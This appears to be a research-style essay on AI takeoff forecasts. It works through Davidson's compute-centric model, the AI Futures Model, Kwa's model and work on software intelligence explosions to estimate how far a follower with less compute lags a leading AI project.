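"Software" here means algorithmic efficiency. Because the factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add. At each step, the simulation calculates effective compute, looks up the share of tasks AI can perform at that level, and works out how much each factor grows before the next step. Automation speeds up the growth of all three factors because AI systems doing research improve algorithms and chips, and AI workers raise world output, which leaves more money for training. The next training run is then bigger and produces AI that can automate more tasks.

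Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, cumulative spending on software research grows about 25% a year. He turns research into progress with a rule fitted to historical data:

*growth of software = r × growth of cumulative research spending*

His estimate of *r* for software is 1.25, so software grows about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. For hardware, *r* is about 5, but FLOP per dollar at first doubles only every three years. Decades of past spending still make up most of the cumulative spending on hardware research, so the total speeds up slowly. Spending on the largest training run grows because the world buys more AI chips and the leader uses a larger share of them. Without help from AI, the run's effective compute grows about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and 0.4 once the leader's share can't rise further.

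The effect of automation comes from a standard economic model. If AI takes over a share *x* of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). Output rises further if AI does far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the remaining human tasks hold it back. The limit is

*maximum boost = 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)*

where *ρ* is a negative number that sets how severe the hold-up is. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. He uses the same reasoning for research. Some tasks also need machines, or computing power for experiments, which extra AI workers can't replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would raise world output sixfold and speed up hardware research 100-fold.

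### From orders of magnitude to years

The length of takeoff is roughly the effective FLOP gap divided by the speed of crossing it. Davidson estimates a gap of four orders of magnitude from comparisons of GPT models and brains, but also considers other evidence. The gap could exceed five orders if AI can learn 20% of tasks by practising for seconds at a time but needs months-long practice for the rest. It could also be smaller, because companies find it hard to automate only part of a job, so an AI that can take over 20% of tasks without much reorganisation may be close to doing them all. Davidson also doubts that 10²⁷ effective FLOP would be enough for 20% automation, so if full automation takes 10³⁶, the gap is less than nine orders.

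Without help from AI, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross at an average of half an order a year. A more careful simulation of the same case gives 12 years, and adding automation cuts this to five. When Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median fell to about three years. This was partly because he excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than it did, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, so that AI might do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of all tasks.

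Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, reduce all this to three cases.

| Case | Effective FLOP gap | Speed, orders of magnitude a year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 orders | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Aggressive | 1 order | 2 | 6 months |
| Conservative | 8 orders | 0.5 | 16 years |

The conservative takeoff lasts 32 times as long as the aggressive one. The gap accounts for a factor of eight and the speed for a factor of four, so uncertainty about the gap matters more.

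In the median case, spending growth slows from 0.5 orders of magnitude a year in the decade before the forecast to 0.3 during takeoff, while algorithmic progress doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 and hardware progress from 0.1 to 0.2. Algorithms therefore supply about 60% of the growth during takeoff, up from 40%. A follower that can't get the leader's methods would miss more of the growth during takeoff than before.

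When Davidson varied one input at a time, the compute needed for full automation affected takeoff speed most, followed by the effective FLOP gap, the penalty for doing research in parallel (doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the speed of progress), and then *r*. If full automation needs relatively little compute, the effective FLOP gap can't be very large, and the leader can cross much of it just by using a larger share of the world's chips.

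Davidson's own estimate of takeoff length has the same median as his simulations but a wider spread. He gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than about four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20 years. The spread is wider because it allows for a sudden jump in capabilities, which his model can't produce, and for delays the model leaves out, such as gathering data, deploying AI and moving people to new jobs.

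### Why a wider gap can bring full automation forward

In the earlier example, lowering only the requirement for 20% automation made takeoff slower and full automation earlier. A simplified version of the model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose full automation needs 10³⁶ effective FLOP and the leader starts at 10²⁶. The leader's effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until it reaches the 20% level and by 1.25 a year afterwards. This 2.5-fold speed-up is about what Davidson attributes to automation.

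| Effective FLOP gap | Years to 20% automation | Length of takeoff | Years to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order | 18 | 0.8 years | 18.8 |
| 4 orders | 12 | 3.2 years | 15.2 |
| 6 orders | 8 | 4.8 years | 12.8 |

Each order of magnitude that moves from before the 20% level to after it lengthens takeoff by 0.8 years. It also brings full automation forward by 1.2 years, because the leader then has AI's help in crossing that order of magnitude.

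Davidson's simulation probably overstates this effect. Its code also uses the effective FLOP gap to set the requirements for lower levels of automation, so a wider gap lowers the requirements for the easiest tasks relative to the 20% level. For example, raising the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, while keeping 20% automation at 10³², lowers the requirement for 5% automation about 12-fold and makes investors wake up roughly two and a half years earlier. Learning that the hardest tasks need more compute gives no obvious reason to think that the easiest ones need less.

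The trade-off also depends on nothing else changing, but whatever makes the gap wide may slow progress in other ways. If harder tasks need data that nobody has, profits may fall short and investment may drop, so both takeoff and full automation come later. In Davidson's own model, full automation comes later if one widens the gap to seven orders of magnitude, makes unautomated tasks a more severe bottleneck in research, and stops AI from making up for a smaller training run by running for longer. The trade-off is therefore valid when only the gap changes, but it is a poor rule for predicting dates from the speed of takeoff.

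### Placing a follower in the leader's takeoff

Davidson's model has no follower, but his figures are enough to add one by arithmetic. Suppose that both projects use the same algorithms and that their effective compute grows by *s* orders of magnitude a year. If the effective FLOP gap is *G* orders, takeoff lasts *G*/*s* years. The follower's lag is log₁₀(*R*)/*s* years. Dividing one by the other gives

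*lag / length of takeoff = log₁₀(R) / G*

The growth rate cancels out, so the follower's position depends only on the size of the two gaps. A tenfold compute gap covers a quarter of a takeoff that spans four orders of magnitude, and all of a takeoff that spans one. The next table applies the formula to the three cases in Davidson's slides.

| Case | Lag, tenfold gap | As a share of takeoff | Lag, hundredfold gap | As a share of takeoff |
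|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 9 months | 29% | 18 months | 57% |
| Aggressive | 6 months | 100% | 12 months | 200% |
| Conservative | 2 years | 13% | 4 years | 25% |

The follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has its shortest lag in the aggressive case, but it also does worst there, because the leader goes through takeoff alone. In the conservative case, the follower is two years behind but has crossed seven of the eight orders of magnitude by the time the leader finishes.

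Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time for progress to spread, so fewer projects matter and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. His slides add that there will be fewer early warnings to draw in other companies and governments. The formula suggests that the effect on a follower depends on why takeoff is fast. If effective compute grows twice as quickly, the length of takeoff and the follower's lag both halve, so the follower is just as far through takeoff when the leader finishes as it would have been with slower growth. If takeoff is fast because the effective FLOP gap is small, the lag stays the same, so the follower has completed less of takeoff when the leader finishes.

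With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the code puts 50% automation at about 10³³·⁷ FLOP and 100% at 10³⁶, and interpolates linearly between them on a logarithmic scale of compute. By this estimate, when the leader reaches full automation, the AI of a follower with a tenth of its compute can perform about 78% of tasks, and that of a follower with a hundredth can perform about 56%.

A follower could probably run enough copies of its AI. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of the first AI able to do all cognitive tasks, so even a small share of the world's chips could replace every human worker. A follower could also make up for a smaller training run by running fewer copies and giving each one longer to think. Davidson suggests that a model with a tenth of the required training might do as well if it had 100 times as long to think. A follower able to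 run a trillion copies would then get the work of 10 billion, which is still more than the number of people alive. But the leader could use the same method to reach full automation earlier, so the follower would still lag behind.

Davidson's limit on the leader's share of chips gives the follower a better chance. He expects the largest training run to use about 10% of the world's AI computing power a few years after investors recognize AI's economic potential. Growth in the leader's training compute then slows from 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to 0.4. A follower that uses 1% can keep raising its share, and if its compute continues to grow at 0.7, it closes a tenfold gap in just over three years, about as long as the median takeoff. But the follower would need suppliers willing to sell it ten times its present share of chips and investors willing to back the second-place project while the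 leader is automating the economy.

### When growth accelerates during takeoff

The formula assumes constant growth, but growth in Davidson's simulations accelerates sharply towards the end. He reports the median doubling times of software and hardware at several points before full automation. These times give a rough estimate of the lag for a tenfold compute gap, if both projects share every improvement and the pace at each point continues.

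| Years before full automation | Software doubles every | FLOP per dollar doubles every | Lag for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 5 months |

The lags don't account for growth in spending, which would shorten them, especially in the earlier rows. The software and hardware medians may also come from different simulations. Still, the lag falls fastest near the end, from two years to five months in one year. A follower that seems too far behind to catch up when takeoff begins could finish within months of the leader.

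This only works if both projects benefit from the acceleration. Suppose a takeoff spans four orders of magnitude, and the leader crosses the first in two years, the second in one year, the third in six months and the last in three months, finishing after three years and nine months. The follower starts with a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

If both projects speed up at the same time, the follower enters takeoff two years after the leader but finishes three months after it. That final lag is 7% of the length of the leader's takeoff, compared with 25% in the constant-growth formula. If each project speeds up only through its own AI, the follower stays two years behind throughout, a lag equal to 53% of the length of the takeoff. When the leader finishes, the follower hasn't crossed the first order of magnitude, and the gap in effective compute has grown from tenfold to more than a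 thousandfold.

A real follower would probably fall between these two cases. Cheaper chips and a richer economy would help every project that can buy chips, but a leader can keep better algorithms to itself. In Davidson's table, software and hardware speed up by similar factors, so both kinds of progress matter.

### How the 2023 forecasts have fared

Davidson's dates now look too late. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, reports that the Full Takeoff Model originally predicted full automation in 2040 with Davidson's own settings, slightly earlier than the median of his main simulations. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model's median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

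Software accounts for much of the error. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubled every two and a half years, although most measurements at the time suggested one to two years. He chose the slower rate in case progress towards fully general AI lagged behind progress on narrow tests, and acknowledged that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years. Ho and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of eight months. In the earlier lag tables, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, whereas Davidson expected only 0.7 even after investors had recognised AI's potential.

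Investment also took off sooner than Davidson assumed. He expected this to happen once AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and he estimated that automating even 1% would require AI to add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at around $20 billion a year. Revenue understates what AI is worth to its users, but this figure still suggests that AI was far from the 6% threshold. Training compute was nevertheless already growing about fivefold a year.

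None of this tests his three-year takeoff directly, because nobody has measured when AI could readily automate 20% of tasks. Faster software progress does make a shorter takeoff more likely. If the gap is 3.5 orders of magnitude and the leader crosses it at a constant 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, takeoff lasts 3.2 years, so automation no longer has to speed up progress much to produce the old median.

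### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project also models a single project. The first stage of its model ends with an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace the leading project's whole coding staff. In the second stage, AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, or much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute an automated coder needs, whereas Davidson anchored his requirement for full automation partly to the human brain.

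The model uses advance forecasts of the leading developer's compute and workforce. The project uses this compute to train models, run experiments and run AI workers. The group's *AI 2027* forecast of April 2025 predicted superhuman coding about five years earlier than the new model does. Forecasting slower growth in the leader's compute and staff explains about one year of the difference, and counting compute for experiments explains about another. The largest part, about two years, comes from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The older model wrongly assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the growth of software efficiency forever, even as further gains got harder to find.

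The definition of an automated coder also depends on the project's compute. The AI has to replace the coding staff while using at most 5% of the leader's compute. A follower with a tenth of the compute but as many programmers would need up to half its supply to run the same AI, leaving much less for training and experiments. If it also has a tenth as many programmers, 5% is enough. A follower with little compute and a large programming staff might therefore have the leader's model and still not find it worthwhile to replace its programmers.

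The date of the automated coder depends most on how METR's trend continues. The AI Futures Project expects each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. With Kokotajlo's inputs, assuming steady exponential growth instead delays the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. If horizons double every four months, as they appear to have done recently, the automated coder still arrives in 2030 under steady growth. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, finds that varying this one assumption can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle it.

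The takeoff that follows depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project expresses this by comparing how long AI takes to double the speed of research with how long the previous doubling took. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. In 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% each takes less than 70% as long as the one before.

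These percentages lead to very different takeoffs. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the last, ten doublings take 19 months. If each instead takes 20% longer than the last, they take 13 years. In the slower simulations, progress towards superintelligence depends on the project getting more compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would presumably stall at a lower level.

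Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance that it arrives within three years. With his inputs, the model outputs 26% and 43%. His three-year estimate is higher mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to making chips and to the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff speeds less than its dates.

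The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because METR had revised its measurements. The group says its next update shortened the timelines slightly again.

These forecasts are for the leading company, and the AI Futures Project says almost nothing about rivals. The one relevant remark is from Kokotajlo, who doesn't expect any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain, the fictional leader in the *AI 2027* scenario. The lag formula given earlier provides a rough date for a follower. If the leader has an automated coder in mid-2028 and effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the compute has one in about mid-2029. The follower's date would be earlier if AI has already sped up research by then and the follower benefits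 too.

### A follower in a simpler model

Kwa's model has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, which makes it easier to see what a compute gap does. It links the share of AI research that AI can automate, *f*, to effective compute:

*f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)*

Here *C* is compute, *S* is software efficiency, and *E* is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of AI research. The exponent *v* sets how quickly further progress automates the rest. Kwa's range for 1/*v* is 1.5 to 4.2.

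Kwa's model includes only one project, but one can add a follower with the same software and a tenth of the compute. With 1/*v* at 3, the follower can automate 32% of AI research when the leader can automate 50%, and almost 98% when the leader reaches 99%. At that later point, people still do 1% of the leader's research and just over 2% of the follower's. Because unautomated work is the bottleneck in Kwa's model, the leader's researchers then get 100 times as much done as they would without AI, while the follower's get 47 times as much done. The follower also has less compute for experiments, which slows its research further.

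Kwa starts with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency growing fivefold. Together that is 13-fold a year, so a tenfold gap again means a lag of about 11 months. He deliberately makes cautious assumptions, such as that AI never automates all research, but the median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032. Unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down, the date moves past 2036 only if automation is slow and returns to research also diminish steeply. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours with educated guesses for most inputs, and he doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He also doesn't use it to forecast takeoff, because it leaves out the superhuman research taste that drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model.

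## When AI does the research: two projects with unequal compute

In the AI Futures Model, takeoff is fast if AI gets better at research more quickly than new ideas get harder to find. The relative speed of these two changes also affects how much a compute gap matters. Once AI systems do the research, a project with ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI researchers.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways in which AI could speed up its own development. In the *software feedback loop*, AI improves algorithms, data and other software, which makes AI better without any new chips. In the second loop, AI designs better chips, and in the third, AI and robots build more of them. Forethought expects the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. It can also repeat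 the fastest, since training a new leading model takes about three months, while putting a new chip design into production takes many months and building a chip factory takes years.

The software loop also favours a compute leader more than the other loops do, since algorithms are easier than chips to keep from rivals. If software alone drives takeoff, Forethought expects power to be concentrated among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If chip design and production have to speed up too, the companies and countries that make chips get a share of that power.

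### Diminishing returns and the parameter r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what happens once AI can replace every researcher at a leading AI company. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the company could use its training chips to run a huge number of copies, perhaps equivalent to millions of top researchers. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and suggest, as a rough figure, that automation would cut the doubling time to a month or two.

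Once AI does the research, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on diminishing returns. A toy model starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings need six and 18 papers, they take three months and four and a half months, and progress slows down. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and each later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. Efficiency in the model then becomes infinite after eight months, so in reality some limit would have to stop the acceleration earlier.

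In Davidson's model, *r*, the *returns to software research*, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With an *r* of 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, and progress then slows. With an *r* of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

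Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing past growth in efficiency with growth in human research effort. Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's central estimates for several kinds of software.

| Type of software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |

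Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. They raise the estimate to between 1 and 4 because efficiency figures omit gains from post-training and from entirely new abilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers had more compute every year. Each new scale of hardware may have made easy discoveries possible that a project with a fixed stock of chips would not get.

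Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and gives about a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1. These estimates are very uncertain, and the data on both research inputs and outputs are poor.

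A formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows why the range is so wide. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Suppose research effort triples every year, roughly in line with that paper's figures for staff and chips at AI companies. Then *r* is 0.8 if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, 1 if it grows threefold, and 2.1 if it grows tenfold. Published estimates of efficiency growth include all three of these growth rates.

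### Two projects that keep their discoveries to themselves

These sources estimate *r* for the field or for one leading project, but they don't calculate how a rival with less compute would fare. The answer can be calculated from a standard equation for research, though the numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts.

Let *A* be a project's software level, meaning its algorithmic efficiency relative to the start, and let *C* be the compute it uses for research. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is proportional to *A* × *C*, because better software gets more work out of the same chips. Then

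*growth rate of A = k × (A × C)^λ × A^(−β) = k × C^λ × A^(λ−β)*

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if *λ* is 1, but only 1.4 times as fast if *λ* is 0.5, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The returns to research are *r* = *λ*/*β*. When *r* is above 1, *λ* is larger than *β*, so growth speeds up as *A* rises.

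Compute affects the speed of progress but not the exponent of *A*. A leader with more chips therefore moves faster, but if its progress accelerates, so does the follower's, only later. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which more compute speeds up research without changing whether AI progress is self-reinforcing.

Suppose that two projects start with the same software and keep a constant amount of compute. Solving the equation gives the time a project needs to raise its software level from 1 to *A*:

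*T = (1 − A^(β−λ)) / ((λ−β) × k × C^λ)*

Only *C* differs between the projects, so the follower needs *R^λ* times as long as the leader to make the same gain. With a tenfold compute gap and a *λ* of 0.5, that is 3.2 times as long. If the leader's software takeoff lasts 12 months, the follower's lasts 38. The next table shows the length of the follower's takeoff, in months, for other values.

| Compute gap (*R*) | *λ* = 0.3 | *λ* = 0.5 | *λ* = 1 |
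|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 21 | 36 |
| 10 | 24 | 38 | 120 |
| 100 | 48 | 120 | 1,200 |

The follower's outlook is much worse here than the earlier equal-growth formula implies, because having less compute also slows its research. With a *λ* of 0.5, widening the compute gap from tenfold to a hundredfold raises the delay from 26 months to 108, whereas the earlier formula would only double it. What helps the follower most is that large numbers of researchers work together inefficiently. Eth and Davidson's doubling times ignore this inefficiency, which amounts to setting *λ* to 1.

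The ratio *R^λ* does not depend on *r*, but *r* determines how far apart the two projects get in the meantime. In the next table, the compute gap is tenfold, *λ* is 0.5, and the leader starts at a pace that would double its software in two months.

| *r* | Leader's software gain after 12 months | Follower's gain after 12 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20-fold | 3.2-fold | 6 |
| 1 | 64-fold | 3.7-fold | 17 |
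| 1.2 | 165-fold | 4.0-fold | 41 |
| 1.5 | 1,200-fold | 4.4-fold | 270 |

The value of *r* has a very large effect on the leader's progress in the first year but hardly any on the follower's, because the follower doesn't get far enough for diminishing returns to matter much. In every row, the follower takes 38 months to match the software the leader had at month 12, and it is still training on a tenth of the leader's compute by then. With an *r* of 1.2, it would need about 50 months to match the effective compute the leader had at month 12.

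If *r* is below 1, the ratio between the two software levels eventually settles at

*R^(λ/(β−λ))*, which equals *R^(r/(1−r))*

For a tenfold gap, the ratio levels off at 10 if *r* is 0.5 and about 215 if *r* is 0.7. It rises slowly, and with *r* at 0.7 and the pace in the table, it is still only about 45 after five years. The lag in time keeps growing even as the ratio levels off.

If *r* is above 1, the ratio grows until the leader runs into a limit, so how long the leader benefits from its lead depends on that limit as well as on *r*. Forethought guesses that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, but also finds it plausible that progress slows after about three. With an *r* of 1.2, the leader would improve its software by three orders of magnitude in 15 months, and the follower would take 48. If software stopped improving there, the two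 projects would have equally good algorithms after four years, and only the original compute gap would remain.

Assuming that both projects start level favours the follower. The first AI able to do all AI research may need as much effective compute as the leader has. The follower would then have to improve its software tenfold, or buy more chips, before its own loop begins. At the growth rate used earlier, 13.5-fold a year, a tenfold gain takes about 11 months. Assuming that compute stays constant could favour either project, depending on which can buy more chips during takeoff.

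### Equal compute and a head start

A project with no more compute than its rival might still lead because it automated research earlier. If the two have equal compute, they follow the same curve, and the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader.

Suppose the follower starts six months late. With an *r* of 1.2 and the same initial pace as before, the leader's software is 10 times as good as the follower's when the follower starts, 17 times as good six months later and 40 times as good after a year. With an *r* of 0.7, the ratio falls from 5.6 to 3.5 and then to 2.7. The same six-month lag therefore gives the leader a growing software advantage if research accelerates and a shrinking one if it slows down.

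*r* therefore matters more for a leader with a head start than for one with more chips. If *r* is below 1, a project whose only advantage was automating first gradually loses its software lead, while one with ten times the compute gets further ahead.

### When discoveries reach the follower

Few projects could keep every discovery secret through a takeoff. Suppose everything the leader discovers reaches the follower *d* months later, through leaks, departing employees or other channels. The follower then has software at least as good as the leader's was *d* months ago, so its software lag can't exceed *d* months.

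With a tenfold compute gap and a *λ* of 0.5, the lag of an isolated follower grows by 0.68 months every month. If discoveries leak after six months, the lag reaches six months after a little under nine months and stops growing. From then on, the follower's own research makes no difference to its software level. Starting from the same software, the follower makes progress at less than a third of the leader's speed, so each of the leader's discoveries leaks before the follower can make it. The follower's software is then at the same level as that of a rival with equal compute to the leader that started six months late.

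The cap limits the lag but not the ratio. The next table compares three cases after 18 months, with an *r* of 1.2. By then the leader's software is about 6,700 times as efficient as at the start. The table leaves out the follower's contribution to shared research, which would raise the leader's pace by at most about 5%.

| What happens to the leader's discoveries | Follower's software gain | Software lag | Ratio of effective compute | Lag in effective compute |
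|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay private | 9-fold | 12 months | 7,700 | over 18 months |
| They leak after six months | 165-fold | 6 months | 400 | 11 months |
| Both projects share them at once | 6,700-fold | none | 10 | 3.5 months |

If all discoveries are shared, the projects differ only in compute, and the lag keeps shrinking as progress accelerates. If discoveries stay private, the follower's effective compute after 18 months is still below the leader's starting level. The same tenfold compute gap can therefore mean a lag of a few months or of years, depending on how well the leader keeps secrets.

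The cap also requires that every discovery eventually leaks. Suppose the leader permanently hides half of its progress, counted in doublings, and the other half leaks after six months. Leaked discoveries alone would give the follower a 13-fold gain by month 18, and its software would be 11 months behind. That is only about a month better than the 12-month lag with no leaks, though the follower's own discoveries would help if they included some of what the leader hid.

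Sharing can also change how fast takeoff is for everyone. Burtsev models several research organisations that benefit from each other's improvements. He gives each a *reproduction number*, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which compares how much a gain in AI capability boosts later research with how much harder the next gain becomes. A small gain leads to bigger ones in later development cycles if the number is above 1, but its effect dies out if the number is below 1.

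A group of organisations can pass this threshold even if none of them would alone. In Burtsev's equations, two projects that each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and that pass improvements to each other with a strength of 0.3, have a combined number of 1.1. If only the follower learns from the leader, the combined number stays at 0.8. So a follower that copies a leader without publishing anything useful may catch up somewhat, but it doesn't help start a self-amplifying takeoff.

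Burtsev's simulations illustrate the trade-off. In one, closed laboratories share little, and the first of them takes 6.1 years to get from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. In another, an open group of laboratories puts in 20% less research effort but takes only 2.8 years. In a third, rival blocs work harder but learn from each other more slowly. This scenario reaches AGI earliest but then takes about 4.4 years to reach superintelligence. Burtsev chose these parameters for illustration, and he doesn't model a compute gap. Still, the simulations are a reason to doubt that more sharing would make takeoff safer just by keeping followers closer to the leader.

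### The limit set by development time

The two-project equation assumes that each improvement immediately speeds up research, but a project usually has to train and test a new model first. Burtsev shows that this delay limits how fast gains can compound, however much compute a project has. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small gain takes at least ten months to double. A leader close to that limit gets little benefit from more chips unless it uses them to shorten the delay, so the *R^λ* formula would overstate its advantage.

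Eth and Davidson doubt that training time would stop a takeoff. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a project could use part of the gain to make training three times faster and the rest to train a model with ten times the effective compute. Projects might also rely more on methods that need little or no retraining. A leader with a large lead can make this trade more easily because it can accept a slightly weaker model to finish sooner. A follower trying to match the leader's best model needs all of its efficiency gain for capability.

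### The dispute over compute for experiments

If a project automates all its researchers but lacks the compute to run more experiments, the extra AI researchers may spend their time waiting for results. One of the main disagreements about the software loop is whether they can find ways around this compute shortage.

Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could often work around limited compute for experiments. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Smaller experiments may also be enough, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose more promising ideas and stop failed runs early. It could also focus on areas such as prompting, which need few large experiments. But some ideas may still need large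 experiments, and Eth and Davidson regard the question as open.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use data to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, which measures how easily research labour can replace research compute. If *σ* is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute limits how much a project can gain by adding AI researchers. Software research could then accelerate without limit only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because it would mean that even a fixed human staff could produce an intelligence explosion.

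The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using a lot more compute per employee, so the size of that response is used to estimate *σ*.

The first version gives a *σ* of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look easy to substitute. Because a company's largest models keep growing, the second version counts how many experiments the company could run at close to the size of those models. It gives a *σ* of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. *σ* cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that more AI labour produces no progress without more of these large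 experiments.

In most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, the two versions still give estimates on opposite sides of 1. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives 2.30 and about zero. However, calculating the price of compute differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that matters, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a value of 1. The optimistic estimate of 2.58 is therefore less secure than it looks.

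The second version has a bigger problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. An estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs at only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time, because they effectively assume that the number of large experiments never changed. The study shows that the results depend heavily on the role of large experiments, but it doesn't show which version is right.

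### What a bottleneck would do to the gap

If experiments are a strict bottleneck, better AI researchers no longer speed up research, and the growth equation becomes

*growth rate of A = k × C^λ × A^(−β)*

The follower still takes *R^λ* times as long to reach any given software level. But because the bottleneck breaks the feedback loop, progress slows for both projects, and the ratio between their software levels tends to *R^r*. For a tenfold compute gap and an *r* of 1.2, that is about 16. Without the bottleneck, the ratio would keep growing until the leader reached a ceiling. If the projects have equal compute, the benefit of a head start fades and the ratio tends to 1. A bottleneck therefore makes compute matter more relative to automating first, but it also limits how far ahead in software a compute leader can get.

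Whitfill and Wu's second version measures experiments relative to the size of a project's own training runs. A follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute that also trains models a tenth as large can therefore run as many experiments near its own frontier as the leader can. If those experiments are the bottleneck, both projects improve their algorithms at the same pace, and the gap in effective compute stays at a factor of ten. This result follows from the equation, but it assumes that discoveries made at the smaller scale are worth as much as those made at the larger one. The earlier results on scale-dependent algorithms suggest that smaller-scale discoveries are often worth less. The leader could also hold its training runs to the follower's size for a while and run ten times as many experiments.

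A compute lead thus helps research most if experiments of a fixed size are enough, and less if every project has to test ideas at the size of its largest models. In the second case, export controls or other limits on a follower's chips would affect its algorithms less, though it would still have fewer chips for training.

### How strong the loop is in 2026

AI already contributes to AI research. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that discovered algorithms that cut language models' training time by 1%. But this falls far short of a feedback loop that can sustain its own acceleration. An *r* above 1 would not be enough by itself to create such a loop while people still do much of the work.

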